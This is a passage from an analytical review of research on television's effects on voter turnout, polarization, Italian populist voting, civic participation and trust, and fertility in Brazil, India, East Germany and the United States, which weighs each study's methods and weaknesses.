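In Norway, by contrast, turnout rose modestly when state television arrived, according to research by the political scientist Rune Sørensen described in BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017). The state lost its monopoly in 1981, and cable companies then brought commercial channels to different places at different times. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that where cable spread further, turnout in municipal elections fell significantly and people came across less political information in the media.

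The Canadian result contradicts any general rule that public television is good for democracy and commercial television bad for it, although the results from the United States and Norway fit that pattern.

| Place and medium | What it carried | Election | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial stations | National news, very little local | Off-year congressional | Fell about 2 points per decade |
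| United States, commercial stations | National news, very little local | Presidential years | No clear change |
| Canada, public stations | National news, some local | Parliamentary | Fell 2.1 points |
| Canada, private stations | National news and more local | Parliamentary | No clear change |
| Norway, state television | Public-service programmes | General result | Rose modestly |
| Norway, commercial cable | Commercial channels | Municipal | Fell |

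Television's effect on voting more plausibly depends on how much information people get about the choice on their ballot, after subtracting what they lose from older sources. In an invented example, a voter gets 20 minutes of news a week about the presidency and 10 about the local race, all from newspapers and radio. Television halves the time she spends on those older sources, leaving 10 minutes and 5, but its bulletins add 10 minutes on the presidency. She now gets as much news as before about the presidency but half as much about the local race. If the station also gave 5 minutes a week to the local race, she would get as much news about both as before.

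This explanation fits the two American rows and the two Canadian ones. Canadian general elections count as local here because voters choose a member for their own district, even when the prime minister's job is at stake. The same explanation may apply to Norway. Norwegians vote for party lists in parliamentary elections, so national news about the parties bears directly on their choice, and state television had no competing entertainment channel. This is conjecture, because comparing two countries can't separate the effect of voting rules from that of their other differences. In the cable case, viewers received less political information overall, and information about municipal politics was probably the easiest to lose.

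Television's effect on turnout also depended on what people had before it. Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, found that turnout fell after television arrived in American counties where many households already had radio, but rose where few did. A family with neither a radio nor a daily paper had little political news for television to displace. DellaVigna and La Ferrara's formula likewise makes a medium's effect depend on what it replaces. Radio itself seems to have raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s, and Gentzkow suggests this may be because it took fewer readers from newspapers than television did.

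Other, less clear evidence also suggests that local information matters. On the Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local?* (2021), Daniel Moskowitz discussed his finding that local television news helps Americans learn about their governors and senators and encourages them to split their votes between parties. Joshua McCrain reported on the same programme that stations covered national politics more after the Sinclair group bought them. *Does Democracy Die in Darkness?*, a research note in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*, found that turnout in mayoral elections across 233 Canadian municipalities was higher where local newspapers were in better health. This is a correlation, and towns with engaged citizens may support better newspapers.

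### Fewer channels, closer parties

Television could also have lowered turnout by making people's political views more alike, whether or not they knew the candidates' names. In Campante and Hojman's model, a new medium can change politics in two ways, the first of which is by changing the variety of content people see. Broadcast television had a handful of similar channels, while newspapers and local radio had offered many different voices. In the model, when everyone watches the same few programmes, their views move closer together, and parties follow them towards the centre. Voters then have less to gain from choosing between the parties, so turnout drops.

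The second route is access. Television takes less skill to follow than a newspaper, so it can draw in people who had ignored politics. In the model, these new voters are mostly moderates, because people with strong views were already voting. Parties again move to the centre to win them, but this time turnout rises.

Television could have reduced polarization by changing people's views or by bringing in new voters. Campante and Hojman measured polarization by the ideological positions of members of Congress. Representatives of counties that got television early became less polarized compared with those of counties that got it later. Turnout fell overall, so the published version, *Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2013), concludes that television worked mainly by changing people's views.

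This could account for some of the decline that Gentzkow attributes to missing information. The two explanations are compatible, but only the information account gives an obvious reason why turnout should have fallen more in markets with many congressional districts. On the other hand, ignorance of House candidates wouldn't by itself make the parties more alike. The variety explanation also depends on viewers having few channels, as they did in the 1950s. With hundreds of channels, people can choose sources that agree with them, and the same model then predicts more polarization.

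### Berlusconi's channels

Television can change whom people vote for as well as whether they vote, even when it carries no politics. Italy allowed private broadcasters only at the local level, so entrepreneurs had chains of local stations show the same programmes at the same time. Silvio Berlusconi launched one such network in 1980, bought two others by 1984, and built them into the company now called Mediaset. Its channels showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, with no news programmes until 1991, while the state broadcaster RAI devoted much of its schedule to news and education.

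*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared municipalities that could receive Mediaset in 1985, when it reached about half of the population, with municipalities that got it over the next few years. Like Olken's Indonesian study, it used differences in reception caused by mountains, comparing places within the same small area. Berlusconi can hardly have placed the transmitters to win votes, because Mediaset had inherited them from the local stations it bought, and he did not announce his party, Forza Italia, until December 1993. After the controls, reception in 1985 was unrelated to how places had voted between 1976 and 1992. It was still slightly related to income and schooling, so the paper adjusted for both.

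An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised Forza Italia's vote share by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in the next four elections, through 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the same municipalities gave an extra 0.5 points to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. The two parties disagreed on much, but both were populist in style and led by a media personality.

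These numbers compare places with a few more or fewer years of entertainment television, not places with and without it. Durante and colleagues estimate that early municipalities had about seven years of Mediaset before 1990 and late ones about four. Dividing 0.85 points by that three-year difference gives 0.28 points a year. The average Italian had five and a half years of access in that decade. If every year of exposure adds the same amount, which Durante and colleagues call a non-trivial assumption, Mediaset's entertainment would have added 0.28 × 5.5, or about 1.5 points, to Forza Italia's vote share. That is a small share of the vote, but many districts were close. They estimate that without the 0.85 points, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 district seats it contested with its main rival in 1994.

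Surveys suggest that the effect came from people who were under 10 in 1985 and people who were 55 or older, the ages with the most heavy viewers. Early exposure made the young group about 8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia and the old group about 10 points more likely, with no clear effect at the ages in between. These estimates are probably too high, because the average effect across all ages in the survey data is 2.9 points, over three times the figure from the official election results.

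The older viewers seem to have formed a habit of watching Mediaset. When it introduced news in 1991, people who had been 55 or older in 1985 were 17 percentage points more likely to rely on its newscasts if they had received the channels early. The newscasts favoured Berlusconi, which would explain these viewers' support for him even if their abilities and values had not changed.

The effect on children is harder to explain. In a 2012 test of adult skills, those who had a stronger early signal scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy and 0.2 lower in literacy, though the literacy result is only marginally significant. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to simple political messages. Both Forza Italia and the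 Five Star Movement did better among less educated and less engaged voters, and their leaders, Berlusconi and Grillo, used plainer language than their rivals. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, reaches the same conclusions.

This chain has weak points. The researchers knew where people lived when they took the test, not where they had grown up, so anyone who had moved could be in the wrong group. Such errors would normally make an effect look smaller, but they could create one if people with better skills were more likely to move to places with poor early reception. Lower interest in politics also did not keep people from voting. In all six elections from 1994 to 2013, turnout was no lower in municipalities with early reception, and in 2013 it was half a percentage point higher. RAI was still supplying political news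 in these places, and by 1994 everyone had Mediaset, so the Italian data reveal little about turnout in the first years of a new channel.

Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, dispute the skills explanation. (This is Davide Angelucci, not the Angelucci who led the American newspaper study.) They argue that the programmes promoted certain values, which later drew people to parties that shared them. Using a 2006 election survey, they found that early access to Mediaset changed people's values more, and more reliably, than their political attitudes.

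Durante and colleagues mostly describe displacement, in which soap operas and cartoons replaced reading and clubs, while Angelucci and De Sio describe a content effect. Both may be true, and we can't separate them using the signal data, because households that could receive Mediaset got both the extra hours of viewing and the values its programmes conveyed. Separating them would require a channel that showed different programmes to similar children for the same number of hours.

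## Did television weaken community life and trust?

The Italian children who could watch Mediaset early were less likely, as adults, to belong to a voluntary association. Robert Putnam had already blamed television for a decline in social capital in the United States, meaning the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. His *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995) reported that Americans' membership of groups had fallen by about a quarter since 1974, and their trust in other people by about a third since 1972. Attendance at public meetings on town or school affairs fell by 39% between 1973 and 1993.

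He first ruled out other explanations, such as overwork. People who worked longer hours belonged to more groups and watched almost 30% less television.

The strongest pattern Putnam found was by year of birth. After he adjusted for education, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups each and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. People did not seem to join more groups as they aged, so each generation was replacing a more sociable one. The timing fit television, which spread through American homes during the 1950s. Heavy viewers also belonged to fewer groups than light viewers with the same education. Putnam used this correlation and the growth in viewing to estimate that television might directly account for a quarter to a half of the decline.

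In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam ultimately attributed about 25% of the decline in American civic engagement to electronic entertainment, chiefly television. He attributed about half to generational change and estimated that the two shares overlapped by 10 to 15 percentage points, because the less civic generations were also the ones raised on television.

The timing of the decline is a problem for the television explanation. In Putnam's data, joining starts to fall with people born in the early 1930s, who had grown up with radio and were about 20 when the licensing freeze ended. If television made them join less, it did so by changing how adults spent their evenings. It should then also have made people born in 1915 join less, but they remained keen joiners. Putnam could answer that people form the habit of joining in their twenties, but that can't be tested with the data on birth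 years.

### Which programmes, and which viewers?

Some critics doubted that participation had fallen much. A reply to Putnam in The American Prospect (2001) argued that better measures would show a smaller decline, and that the history of television did not support blaming it.

Others accepted the decline but objected to treating all television alike. *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (Norris, 1996) used a large survey of political and civic activity and found that people who watched more television in total took part less, but people who watched more news and public affairs programmes took part more. Joseph Cappella and colleagues then looked at trust and found no such benefit from news, though viewers of cheerful sitcoms such as *Friends* were more trusting than other people. Both results appear in *Civic Engagement, Interpersonal Trust, and Television Use* (Shah, 1998), which analysed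 3,613 questionnaires from a 1995 consumer survey and also found that the relationship between viewing and civic life depended on the type of programme.

These findings show that total viewing hours are a crude measure, but they have the same weakness as Putnam's findings, because people who already care about public life choose to watch the news.

The political scientist Eric Uslaner thought that a person's outlook explained the correlation, because pessimists trust strangers less and may also prefer to stay at home with the television. When he took outlook into account, the link between viewing and trust disappeared, and so did any sign that viewing took time from civic activity. But if television makes people pessimistic, as Putnam suspected, then adjusting for pessimism removes part of the effect he was trying to measure. A later survey of 1,800 Americans aged 14 to 22 found that heavier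 viewers were still less trusting and less active after a similar adjustment. It also suggested that some of the causation ran the other way, with civic activity reducing young people's viewing.

*Whom Do You Trust?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes a second objection from Uslaner. The share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from 58% in 1960 to 36% in 1998, although television viewing had levelled off towards the end of that period. This is evidence against the claim that trust depends on how much television people currently watch. It is weaker evidence against Putnam's generational version, in which trust keeps falling as long as people raised on television are replacing people who were not.

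### Extra channels in Javanese villages

More surveys of this kind could not settle the argument. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) studied Indonesian villages where mountains affect television reception. He surveyed more than 600 of them in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. A typical village had about 4,400 people and 179 groups, including Koran study circles, neighbourhood associations, school committees and teams of volunteers who repaired shared facilities. His interviewers counted the groups by asking the head of each hamlet to list every one there. They also asked randomly chosen adults which groups they had taken part in over the past three months.

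Olken compared villages within the same district, where mountains accounted for most of the differences in reception. On average, households could receive five of the nine channels he asked about.

He then checked whether the number of channels was related to 24 characteristics of the villages, many of them recorded in 1990, before private television arrived. Three were, and one was worrying because places with better reception had already been less likely to have a social welfare group in 1990. All three relationships lost statistical significance when he dropped the two subdistricts, out of 155, with the most extreme reception. His main results exclude those two, but including them gave similar results.

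| Outcome | Average | Change with one more channel |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio per day | 180 minutes | +14 minutes |
| Groups in the village | 179 | −7% |
| Groups that include a savings club | – | −14% |
| Types of group an adult took part in, over three months | 4.3 | −0.19 |
| Meetings an adult attended, over three months | 23 | −1 (could be chance) |
| Adults who trust people in general | 25% | −3.6 points |
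| Adults who trust people in their village | 52% | −5.3 points |
| Adults who trust people in their neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |

Half of the extra 14 minutes was television and half was radio. Olken could not separate their effects because a mountain that blocks one signal usually blocks the other. Having more channels led people who already owned a set to watch more, but it did not lead more households to buy one.

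Fourteen extra minutes of media a day adds up to 21 hours over three months, and the average adult attended about one fewer meeting in that time. If a meeting lasts two hours, the missed meeting accounts for only about a tenth of the extra media time. Even so, there were 7% fewer groups, probably because a group can fold when a few members stop coming.

Savings clubs are especially fragile because they need enough reliable members. At each meeting, every member pays into a pot and one member takes it home. The sums people paid at each meeting did not change with television reception, so fewer clubs meant less saving of this kind. Koran study and other religious groups showed no clear decline. Informal visits did not replace the lost meetings and may also have declined, mostly visits to and from homes without a television.

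Trust fell as well, although Olken measured it only by asking people. Trust in immediate neighbours, whom people meet anyway, barely changed, while trust in the rest of the village fell by 5.3 points. We would expect this if people had learned to trust other villagers by sitting in meetings with them, and Shah likewise found that joining groups leads to trust more than trust leads to joining. But trust in the president of Indonesia also fell, by 3.3 points, which lower participation in village groups cannot explain. The content of the new channels probably mattered too.

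Olken tested the result on a national dataset. Outside the capital, Indonesians had only the state channel until 1993, and by the mid-2000s they had up to eleven. He compared how participation changed in places that gained many channels and in places that gained few. Each extra channel reduced the share of people who took part in any social organization by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When he used only the differences in reception that a model of the terrain predicted, the estimated reduction was 8 points per channel.

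That agreement provides less support than it appears to. The national figures on reception came from village heads, and when Olken used the same figures in his Java survey, they predicted neither viewing time nor the number of groups. The national decline also included religious groups, which had shown no clear decline in Java. The Java survey is the better evidence because it measured reception, viewing and participation in the same villages.

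### The roads did not get worse

Putnam's interest in clubs grew out of a study of government in Italy, which led him to conclude that public institutions perform better where citizens are more involved in their communities. Olken could check this because every village in his survey was building a road with public money. Each village had to hold open meetings to plan the work and account for the spending. Interviewers attended four meetings in each village and recorded who came, who spoke and what was discussed. When the road was finished, engineers dug samples out of it, surveyed local prices and wages, and estimated its actual cost. The gap between that estimate and the village's accounts averaged about 24%.

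With each extra channel, attendance at the meetings fell by 3%, and the people who stayed away were mostly officials and informal leaders. The number of people who spoke did not change, nor did the chance that someone raised a problem of corruption. The missing money did not increase either. It fell by an estimated 3.3 percentage points per channel, with a margin of error from a fall of 7 points to a rise of less than half a point. Olken warns that this apparent improvement is not robust, but the estimate stayed negative in every version of the analysis he tried.

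The villages lost groups and trust, but their leaders did not steal more. This weakens the claim that losing social capital does political harm, at least for this kind of decision. One explanation is that the people who stopped attending meetings had never checked the accounts. This fits an earlier experiment in the same villages, in which Olken sent extra invitations at random to bring more people to the meetings, and the amount of missing money did not change measurably.

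Olken's result may not apply to governments that nobody audits. The road money came from a national programme with rules about meetings, and officials had told some villages to expect an outside audit. Television could also have improved honesty in some other way, hiding the harm from the loss of groups, although television news almost never covered individual villages. Olken could not study voting, which fell when television reached American counties, because 99% of his respondents said they had voted.

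### Before and after television in Notel

When Putnam made his case, he could cite only one study that followed communities as television arrived. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams studied a town in British Columbia that had no television until late 1973 because its valley blocked the signal. She called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns. Unitel received one Canadian channel, and Multitel also received the three American networks. Her team collected data in all three towns just before Notel got its transmitter and again two years later, and published the results in *The Impact of Television* (1986).

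Notel's residents had been the most active in community life, but their participation fell once they had television. Putnam called this a major effect, seen in social, recreational and community activities and among people of all ages.

Before television, adults in Notel were also better at solving a puzzle that required an unusual idea, and those who failed kept trying for longer. The researchers asked fourth and seventh graders to think of as many uses as they could for everyday objects. Notel's children thought of more than children in the other towns before television arrived, and about as many afterwards. Vocabulary showed no such difference. Younger children in Notel also read more fluently before television, but they lost that advantage after it arrived. Williams's team concluded that television slows children's progress in learning to read, probably because those who find reading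 hard would rather watch television than practise.

Observers watched 45 first and second graders at play and watched the same children again two years later. Aggressive acts such as hitting, pushing and biting rose by 160% in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns.

The reading and creativity results are convincing. Notel's children started ahead of children in two towns that already had television and ended level with them, as we would expect if television caused the difference. The aggression results fit less well. Notel's children were no less aggressive than the others before television arrived, but afterwards they became more aggressive than children who had watched it for years. Perhaps communities learn to manage television's effects on children, or perhaps something else caused the increase.

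Only one town, Notel, gained television, so the effects of any other local change between 1973 and 1975, such as a new head teacher or the loss of the man who ran the hockey team, would look the same in the data. Testing 450 children instead of 45 would make the estimate for Notel more precise but would not solve this problem, because the children all share one school and the same local events. A rollout across hundreds of counties averages out such events. With three towns, the best evidence against a local cause is that many separate measures moved in the expected direction, although a general decline in the town might produce the same pattern.

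### How much of the decline?

The results from Java and Notel both support the view that television reduces participation in groups. Using these results to estimate television's share of the American decline is risky. Olken's estimates imply that each extra daily minute of television or radio reduces the number of types of group a person takes part in by 0.3%. American viewing rose 50% between 1965 and 1995, or roughly an hour a day if people were watching about three hours by 1995. At the Javanese rate, an extra hour would reduce the number of types of group by 18% (60 × 0.3), compared with the drop of about a quarter in membership that Putnam reported.

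Taken literally, Olken's rate implies that television explains about 70% of the decline, far more than Putnam claimed. But its margin of error is so wide that the same hour of television could mean a fall of 39% or a rise of 2%. The rate also includes the damage to groups that lose members, and people in a Javanese village have different alternatives to an evening of television than people in Ohio do.

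The 1950s are another reason for doubt. By 1965 Americans had gone from watching no television to watching about two hours a day, which at the same rate should have cut joining by more than a third. Yet Putnam dates the start of the decline to the 1960s. He argues that the growth of college education hid the damage for a while, since graduates join more groups, but education would have had to offset a very large drop.

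Television probably caused some of the decline in people joining clubs and civic groups. Putnam's estimate that it caused 25% of the decline is a reasonable guess, but the causal evidence fits a tenth or a half about equally well. The American rollout would have been a much better test than either Java or Notel, but nobody kept records of club attendance in 1950 comparable to the vote counts that exist for every county.

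## Did television change how many children people had?

Researchers have made a stronger case that the programmes themselves mattered for births than for savings clubs, where television can reduce participation just by taking up people's evenings. The number of children a couple has depends on religion, money and custom, so a soap opera that can change it can probably change smaller decisions too. DellaVigna and La Ferrara count family choices among the clearest cases of a substantial media effect.

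### Small families in Brazilian soap operas

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates, fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government did not plan this. The military regime wanted more people in remote border areas, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991.

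La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) asked in *Soap Operas and Fertility* whether the two trends were connected. Most Brazilians of every class watched the eight o'clock novela, a nightly soap opera, and the Globo network made nearly all of these novelas. The researchers coded the plots of 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

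The families in Globo's novelas were small, but the network was not campaigning for smaller families. The 2008 draft of the study by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea suggests they were small partly because a novela follows four or five families, and the cast would become unmanageable if each had six children. Several leading writers were also in trouble with the dictatorship, and they filled their plots with independent women, adultery and criticism of religious tradition. In a focus group in the early 1990s, women used photographs and drawings to portray the typical television family as small, rich and happy, and the typical ordinary family as larger, poor and unhappy.

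Globo's signal reached four of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. It reached the most developed areas first, where people already had fewer children, so the researchers used difference-in-differences and adjusted for changes in wealth, schooling, marriage and medical staff. Successive governments also used broadcasting licences to reward allies, and President José Sarney's gave many to companies linked to congressmen who later voted to extend his term. This favouritism makes it less likely that Globo expanded towards places where births were about to fall.

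Women in areas with Globo were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, which is 5% below the average. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the researchers as saying that an extra 1.6 years of schooling for women goes with a drop of the same size. If the effect were the same at every age, women who lived in range of the signal from age 15 to 49 would each have about 0.18 fewer children (0.005 × 35), or roughly one fewer for every six women.

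The researchers estimate that Globo's expansion accounted for about 7% of the fall in births between 1980 and 1991. The total fertility rate dropped by 1.5 children per woman over those years, so Globo's share would be about a tenth of a child. That is a large effect for light entertainment, but most of the decline had other causes.

The evidence on timing is good. In the ten years before Globo arrived in an area, births there showed no sign of an early decline. They fell about a year after it arrived and then stayed lower by a similar amount. Because the drop stayed about the same size, Goodman-Bacon's problem with effects that grow over time is less of a concern here. Women aged 45 to 54, who had almost all finished having children, showed no change. Among women who had moved in the previous ten years, Globo coverage in the place they had left predicted fewer births, which a new clinic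 or factory in their current town can't explain.

The women who responded most were poor and had little schooling. In the 2008 draft, Globo reduced the yearly chance of a birth by 1.4 percentage points for a woman with no schooling. The effect shrank by about 0.2 percentage points for each year of schooling, reaching zero at seven or eight years. Educated women already had fewer children, and they could learn about other ways of living from books or from friends with small families.

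Births did not clearly change among women under 25, but fell by about 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Most of these older women already had children and decided to stop. Brazil's overall fertility decline followed the same pattern. Women in their early twenties had borne as many children in 1991 as in 1970, while the average for women in their early thirties fell from 4.4 to 3.2.

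### Were viewers copying the characters?

Globo's arrival gave an area both novelas and something to do in the evening, so the fall in births alone can't show which mattered. La Ferrara and colleagues looked for the novelas' influence on behaviour by comparing the most popular names for babies born around 1994 with the names of that year's main characters, which tend to be unusual. At least one character's name was among the top 20 in 33% of areas with Globo and 8.5% of areas without it.

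This shows that people followed the novelas closely enough to name their children after the characters. It doesn't show that they copied family size. Also, only 47 of the 366 areas in the comparison lacked Globo. The evidence on births is more useful. The researchers compared women after seasons in which a heroine rose in society with women after seasons in which none did. They also compared women within four years of a heroine's age with older and younger women. The 2008 draft gives these estimates.

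| Women in areas with Globo | Change in the yearly chance of a birth |
|---|---|
| After a season in which no heroine rose socially | −0.30 points |
| After a season in which one did | −0.62 points |
| Not close in age to a heroine | −0.45 points |
| Within four years of a heroine's age | −0.75 points |

If heroines act as role models, a woman of 33 who sees a heroine her own age with one child, a good flat and an interesting life should change her idea of a normal family. A heroine of 50 should influence her less if she compares herself less with someone that age. Plots with social mobility appeared in some years and not in others, so a steady downward trend in births could not easily produce the first gap.

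The age result has a weakness, because Globo had its largest effect on women in their late twenties and thirties overall. If heroines were usually that age, part of the gap would reflect viewers' age rather than their resemblance to the character. The heroines' ages varied a good deal from year to year, so viewers' age probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The researchers also looked at a rival network, SBT, which relied on imported shows, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no significant effect on births, which they took as a sign that viewers needed characters whose lives resembled their own. I find this test much weaker than the others. Among women who could not receive Globo, SBT's estimated effect was a drop of 0.4 points, nearly the same as Globo's. The margin of error was wide, from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3, because few areas had SBT without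 Globo. We can't tell from these data whether the imported shows had less effect.

Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the same rollout to study marriage. Only 29% of the leading female characters were married, and 26% were unfaithful to a partner. Separation and divorce rose in areas that Globo reached.

### Cable in Indian villages

The Brazilian study had to infer changes in attitudes from behaviour, because a census records births but not what people think. Jensen and Oster asked Indian villagers about their attitudes directly, in interviews held in five states each year from 2001 to 2003. Many of the new cable programmes showed city life, with women who had more schooling, married later, worked outside the home and had a say in family decisions.

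After cable arrived, women were less likely to be pregnant, and more of the younger children went to school. Women also named fewer situations in which a man may beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in household decisions. In their working paper, Jensen and Oster estimate that some of these changes in attitude were equivalent to about five years of education.

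That is very fast, since a village that got cable during the survey had at most two years of it by the last interview, and some had much less. Attitudes to sons and wives in rural India depend on dowries, inheritance and the expectation that sons will support their parents in old age, none of which cable altered. It would be surprising if a year or two of television weakened these attitudes as much as five years of schooling.

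Cable may have changed what women said sooner than it changed what they believed. A woman who has watched urban dramas for a year has a better idea of which answer about wife-beating an educated interviewer will approve of. Her answer could change while her opinion and her husband's conduct stayed the same. The questions on autonomy have a similar problem, because they record her account of who makes decisions, not who actually makes them.

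The pregnancy result is the most reassuring because pregnancy is harder to misreport. But a three-year survey can't show how many children a woman will eventually have. Jensen and Oster attributed most of the drop in pregnancies to longer gaps between births, and women who wait longer may still have the same number of children. The estimates also depend on just the 21 villages that got cable during the survey.

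Research on a Cambodian radio station gives some independent support for the finding on autonomy. The station's founders wanted to change stereotypes about women. Cheung (2012) used differences in reception caused by terrain, as Olken did, and found that women within the station's range had more say at home and that more children attended primary school. Cheung could not rule out either that women told interviewers what they thought they wanted to hear about household decisions, although school attendance is less open to that objection.

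### Western channels in East Germany

When television spread in Brazil and India, both countries were changing quickly in many ways, and viewers may have learned from it that small families were possible. East Germany allows a test in a richer country where women already had jobs, nurseries and contraception. The state ran these services to a common standard. In 1972 about 76% of working-age women were employed both in the districts that could receive Western television and in those that could not, and nursery enrolment was similar. Very few people moved between regions.

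West Germany placed transmitters along the border so that East Germans could watch its channels, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden or parts of the north-east. *Television and fertility* (Bönisch and Hyll, 2022) uses this gap in coverage to study fertility. More than 80% of East German households had a set by 1975, and those without Western channels watched the state's own, so the study compares two kinds of television rather than television with no television.

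The East German government wanted couples to have two or three children, and the families in its television series had about four, with a mother who also worked. Stories about the strain of combining work and motherhood were taboo. On West German television, fewer than 8% of female characters had children, and most were young and unmarried.

Bönisch and Hyll followed 14 East German districts from 1962 to 1987. The government campaigned against aerials that picked up Western television in the 1960s but tolerated them from 1973, when its leader Erich Honecker said that anyone could watch. From then on, births in districts with Western reception were about 5.6% lower than the trend in the other districts implied. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 2.7% and 8.3%. Before 1973, the two groups of districts had not clearly differed in trend.

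Bönisch and Hyll also used a survey from the winter of 1988–89, which the authorities had kept secret. It covered about 1,500 women with an average age of 23. Around Dresden, 5% watched Western television every day, compared with 62% elsewhere. About 20% of the women there had two or more children, compared with 14% elsewhere. They used residence near Dresden as an instrumental variable for viewing. After adjusting for age, income and marriage, they estimated that regular Western viewing reduced the number of children a woman had by 0.13.

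The survey estimate is less precise than it looks. All the women without reception lived in one region, so anything else particular to Dresden would look like an effect of television, as a local event would have in Notel. The district analysis is better, but it still has only three districts without reception. East Germany also legalized abortion in 1972, a year before the period in which Bönisch and Hyll expected television to matter. If women used the law more in some districts than in others, the resulting difference in births could be mistaken for an effect of television.

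Most women in the survey were also too young to have finished having children, so some may have postponed a birth rather than given it up. Among those aged 22 or over, watching Western television had no clear effect on whether they had any children, but it reduced how many they had. This resembles the pattern in Brazil, where women had a first child as before but stopped having children sooner.

If the estimate is roughly right, role models can affect births even where women don't need television to learn about contraception or paid work. But we can't tell from the comparison whether Western programmes lowered births or Eastern ones raised them. Besides small families, Western channels showed a much wealthier world, and earlier research found that East Germans who could watch them wanted more consumer goods. A couple might have put off a second child to save for a car, even if the small families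 on screen had no influence on them.

### An American show about teenage mothers

The American programme *16 and Pregnant*, which began on MTV in 2009, gave viewers an example to avoid by following teenagers through pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. To test whether it reduced teenage births, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared television markets where many people watched it with markets where few did. Teenagers may have been keener to watch where teenage pregnancy was common, so Kearney and Levine used MTV's ratings from before the show began as an instrumental variable for its viewership.

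Google searches and tweets mentioning birth control or abortion rose on days when a new episode of MTV's *16 and Pregnant* came out. Kearney and Levine estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 5.7% in its first 18 months, which would be about a third of the national decline over that period. The effect was similar for women up to 24 and faded at older ages, as we would expect given MTV's young audience.

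A 5.7% drop in births among all teenagers is a large effect for one cable programme. If a fifth of teenage girls watched it attentively, it would have had to lower births among those viewers by more than a quarter, unless they also influenced their friends.

The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reanalysed the data in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). They objected mainly that births had not been following parallel trends in areas with many MTV viewers and areas with few. When they applied the same method to earlier years, they found an apparent effect before the show existed. They also found that the search and Twitter results depended heavily on which periods they included and how they weighted the data. They concluded that the original study was uninformative about teenage births.

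Kearney and Levine replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016). They pointed out that their critics had reproduced every result in the original paper. They argued that the false effect appeared in one particular earlier window, and that in the period they had studied, 2005 to 2010, the trends were parallel until the show began and then diverged. They also said their estimate held up in nearly all of the critics' alternative analyses.

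I think the critics have the stronger argument. The reply shows that something changed in high-MTV areas around 2009, but the false effect shows that birth trends in those areas could diverge from trends elsewhere without the show. The deep recession was an obvious possible cause of another divergence in 2009, because it was reducing births by different amounts in different places. Using MTV's earlier audience as an instrumental variable doesn't solve this if the recession also affected places with many MTV viewers differently.

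So neither the 5.7% estimate nor the claim that the show caused a third of the decline should carry much weight. But a slow regional trend can't explain why people searched for birth control on the evening of an episode. The show probably did prompt some teenagers to seek information, although the size of that response is uncertain too.

### Did television just replace sex?

Television could also have lowered births through a displacement effect, without influencing anyone's ideas about families. Couples who stay up watching may have less sex, and single people who stay in to watch may meet fewer partners.

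Using household surveys of nearly 4 million people in 80 countries, Burke, Lucas and Wilson found that people with a television at home were about 6% less likely to have had sex in the past week. Differences in wealth did not seem to explain the gap, but owners and non-owners may differ in other ways that do. Even if television caused the whole gap, births would fall by less than 6%, because many couples use contraception and, among those who don't, having sex slightly less often reduces the chance of conceiving by a smaller proportion.

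The figure is still close enough to Globo's 5% that we can't dismiss displacement on size alone. The speed of the Brazilian response also fits displacement, because television can take up a couple's evenings as soon as the signal arrives, while we might expect ideals of family life to change gradually over years of viewing.

Other details suggest that television did not lower fertility mainly by reducing courtship or sex. If it had mainly kept young people from courting, first births should have come later, but Globo had no clear effect on women under 25. If it had mainly kept couples from having sex, the effect should have been large in the households most likely to own a set, but it was largest among the poor, who were less likely to own one. This second argument is only suggestive, because richer couples were probably using more contraception, so having less sex would have reduced their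 births less.

People in East Germany had television with or without Western reception, so a difference in viewing time is a less likely explanation. There is one hint that Western television affected relationships. In the survey, 18% of women in regions with Western reception lived with a partner, compared with 26% around Dresden, although similar shares were married. Bönisch and Hyll treated this gap as a background difference and adjusted for it. If Western television caused the gap, by changing how young people spent their evenings or what they wanted from a relationship, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect they were trying to measure.

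The Brazilian age comparison gives the best indication of how much of the fall in births only the content can explain. Women of 33 and 43 spend the same evening watching a novela, so displacement alone gives no reason for births to fall more among women whose age matches that year's heroine. The effect was 0.75 points for matched women, 0.3 points larger than for unmatched women. The remaining 0.45 points could come from the stories, the hours spent watching them, or both.

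## Did television help or harm children's learning?

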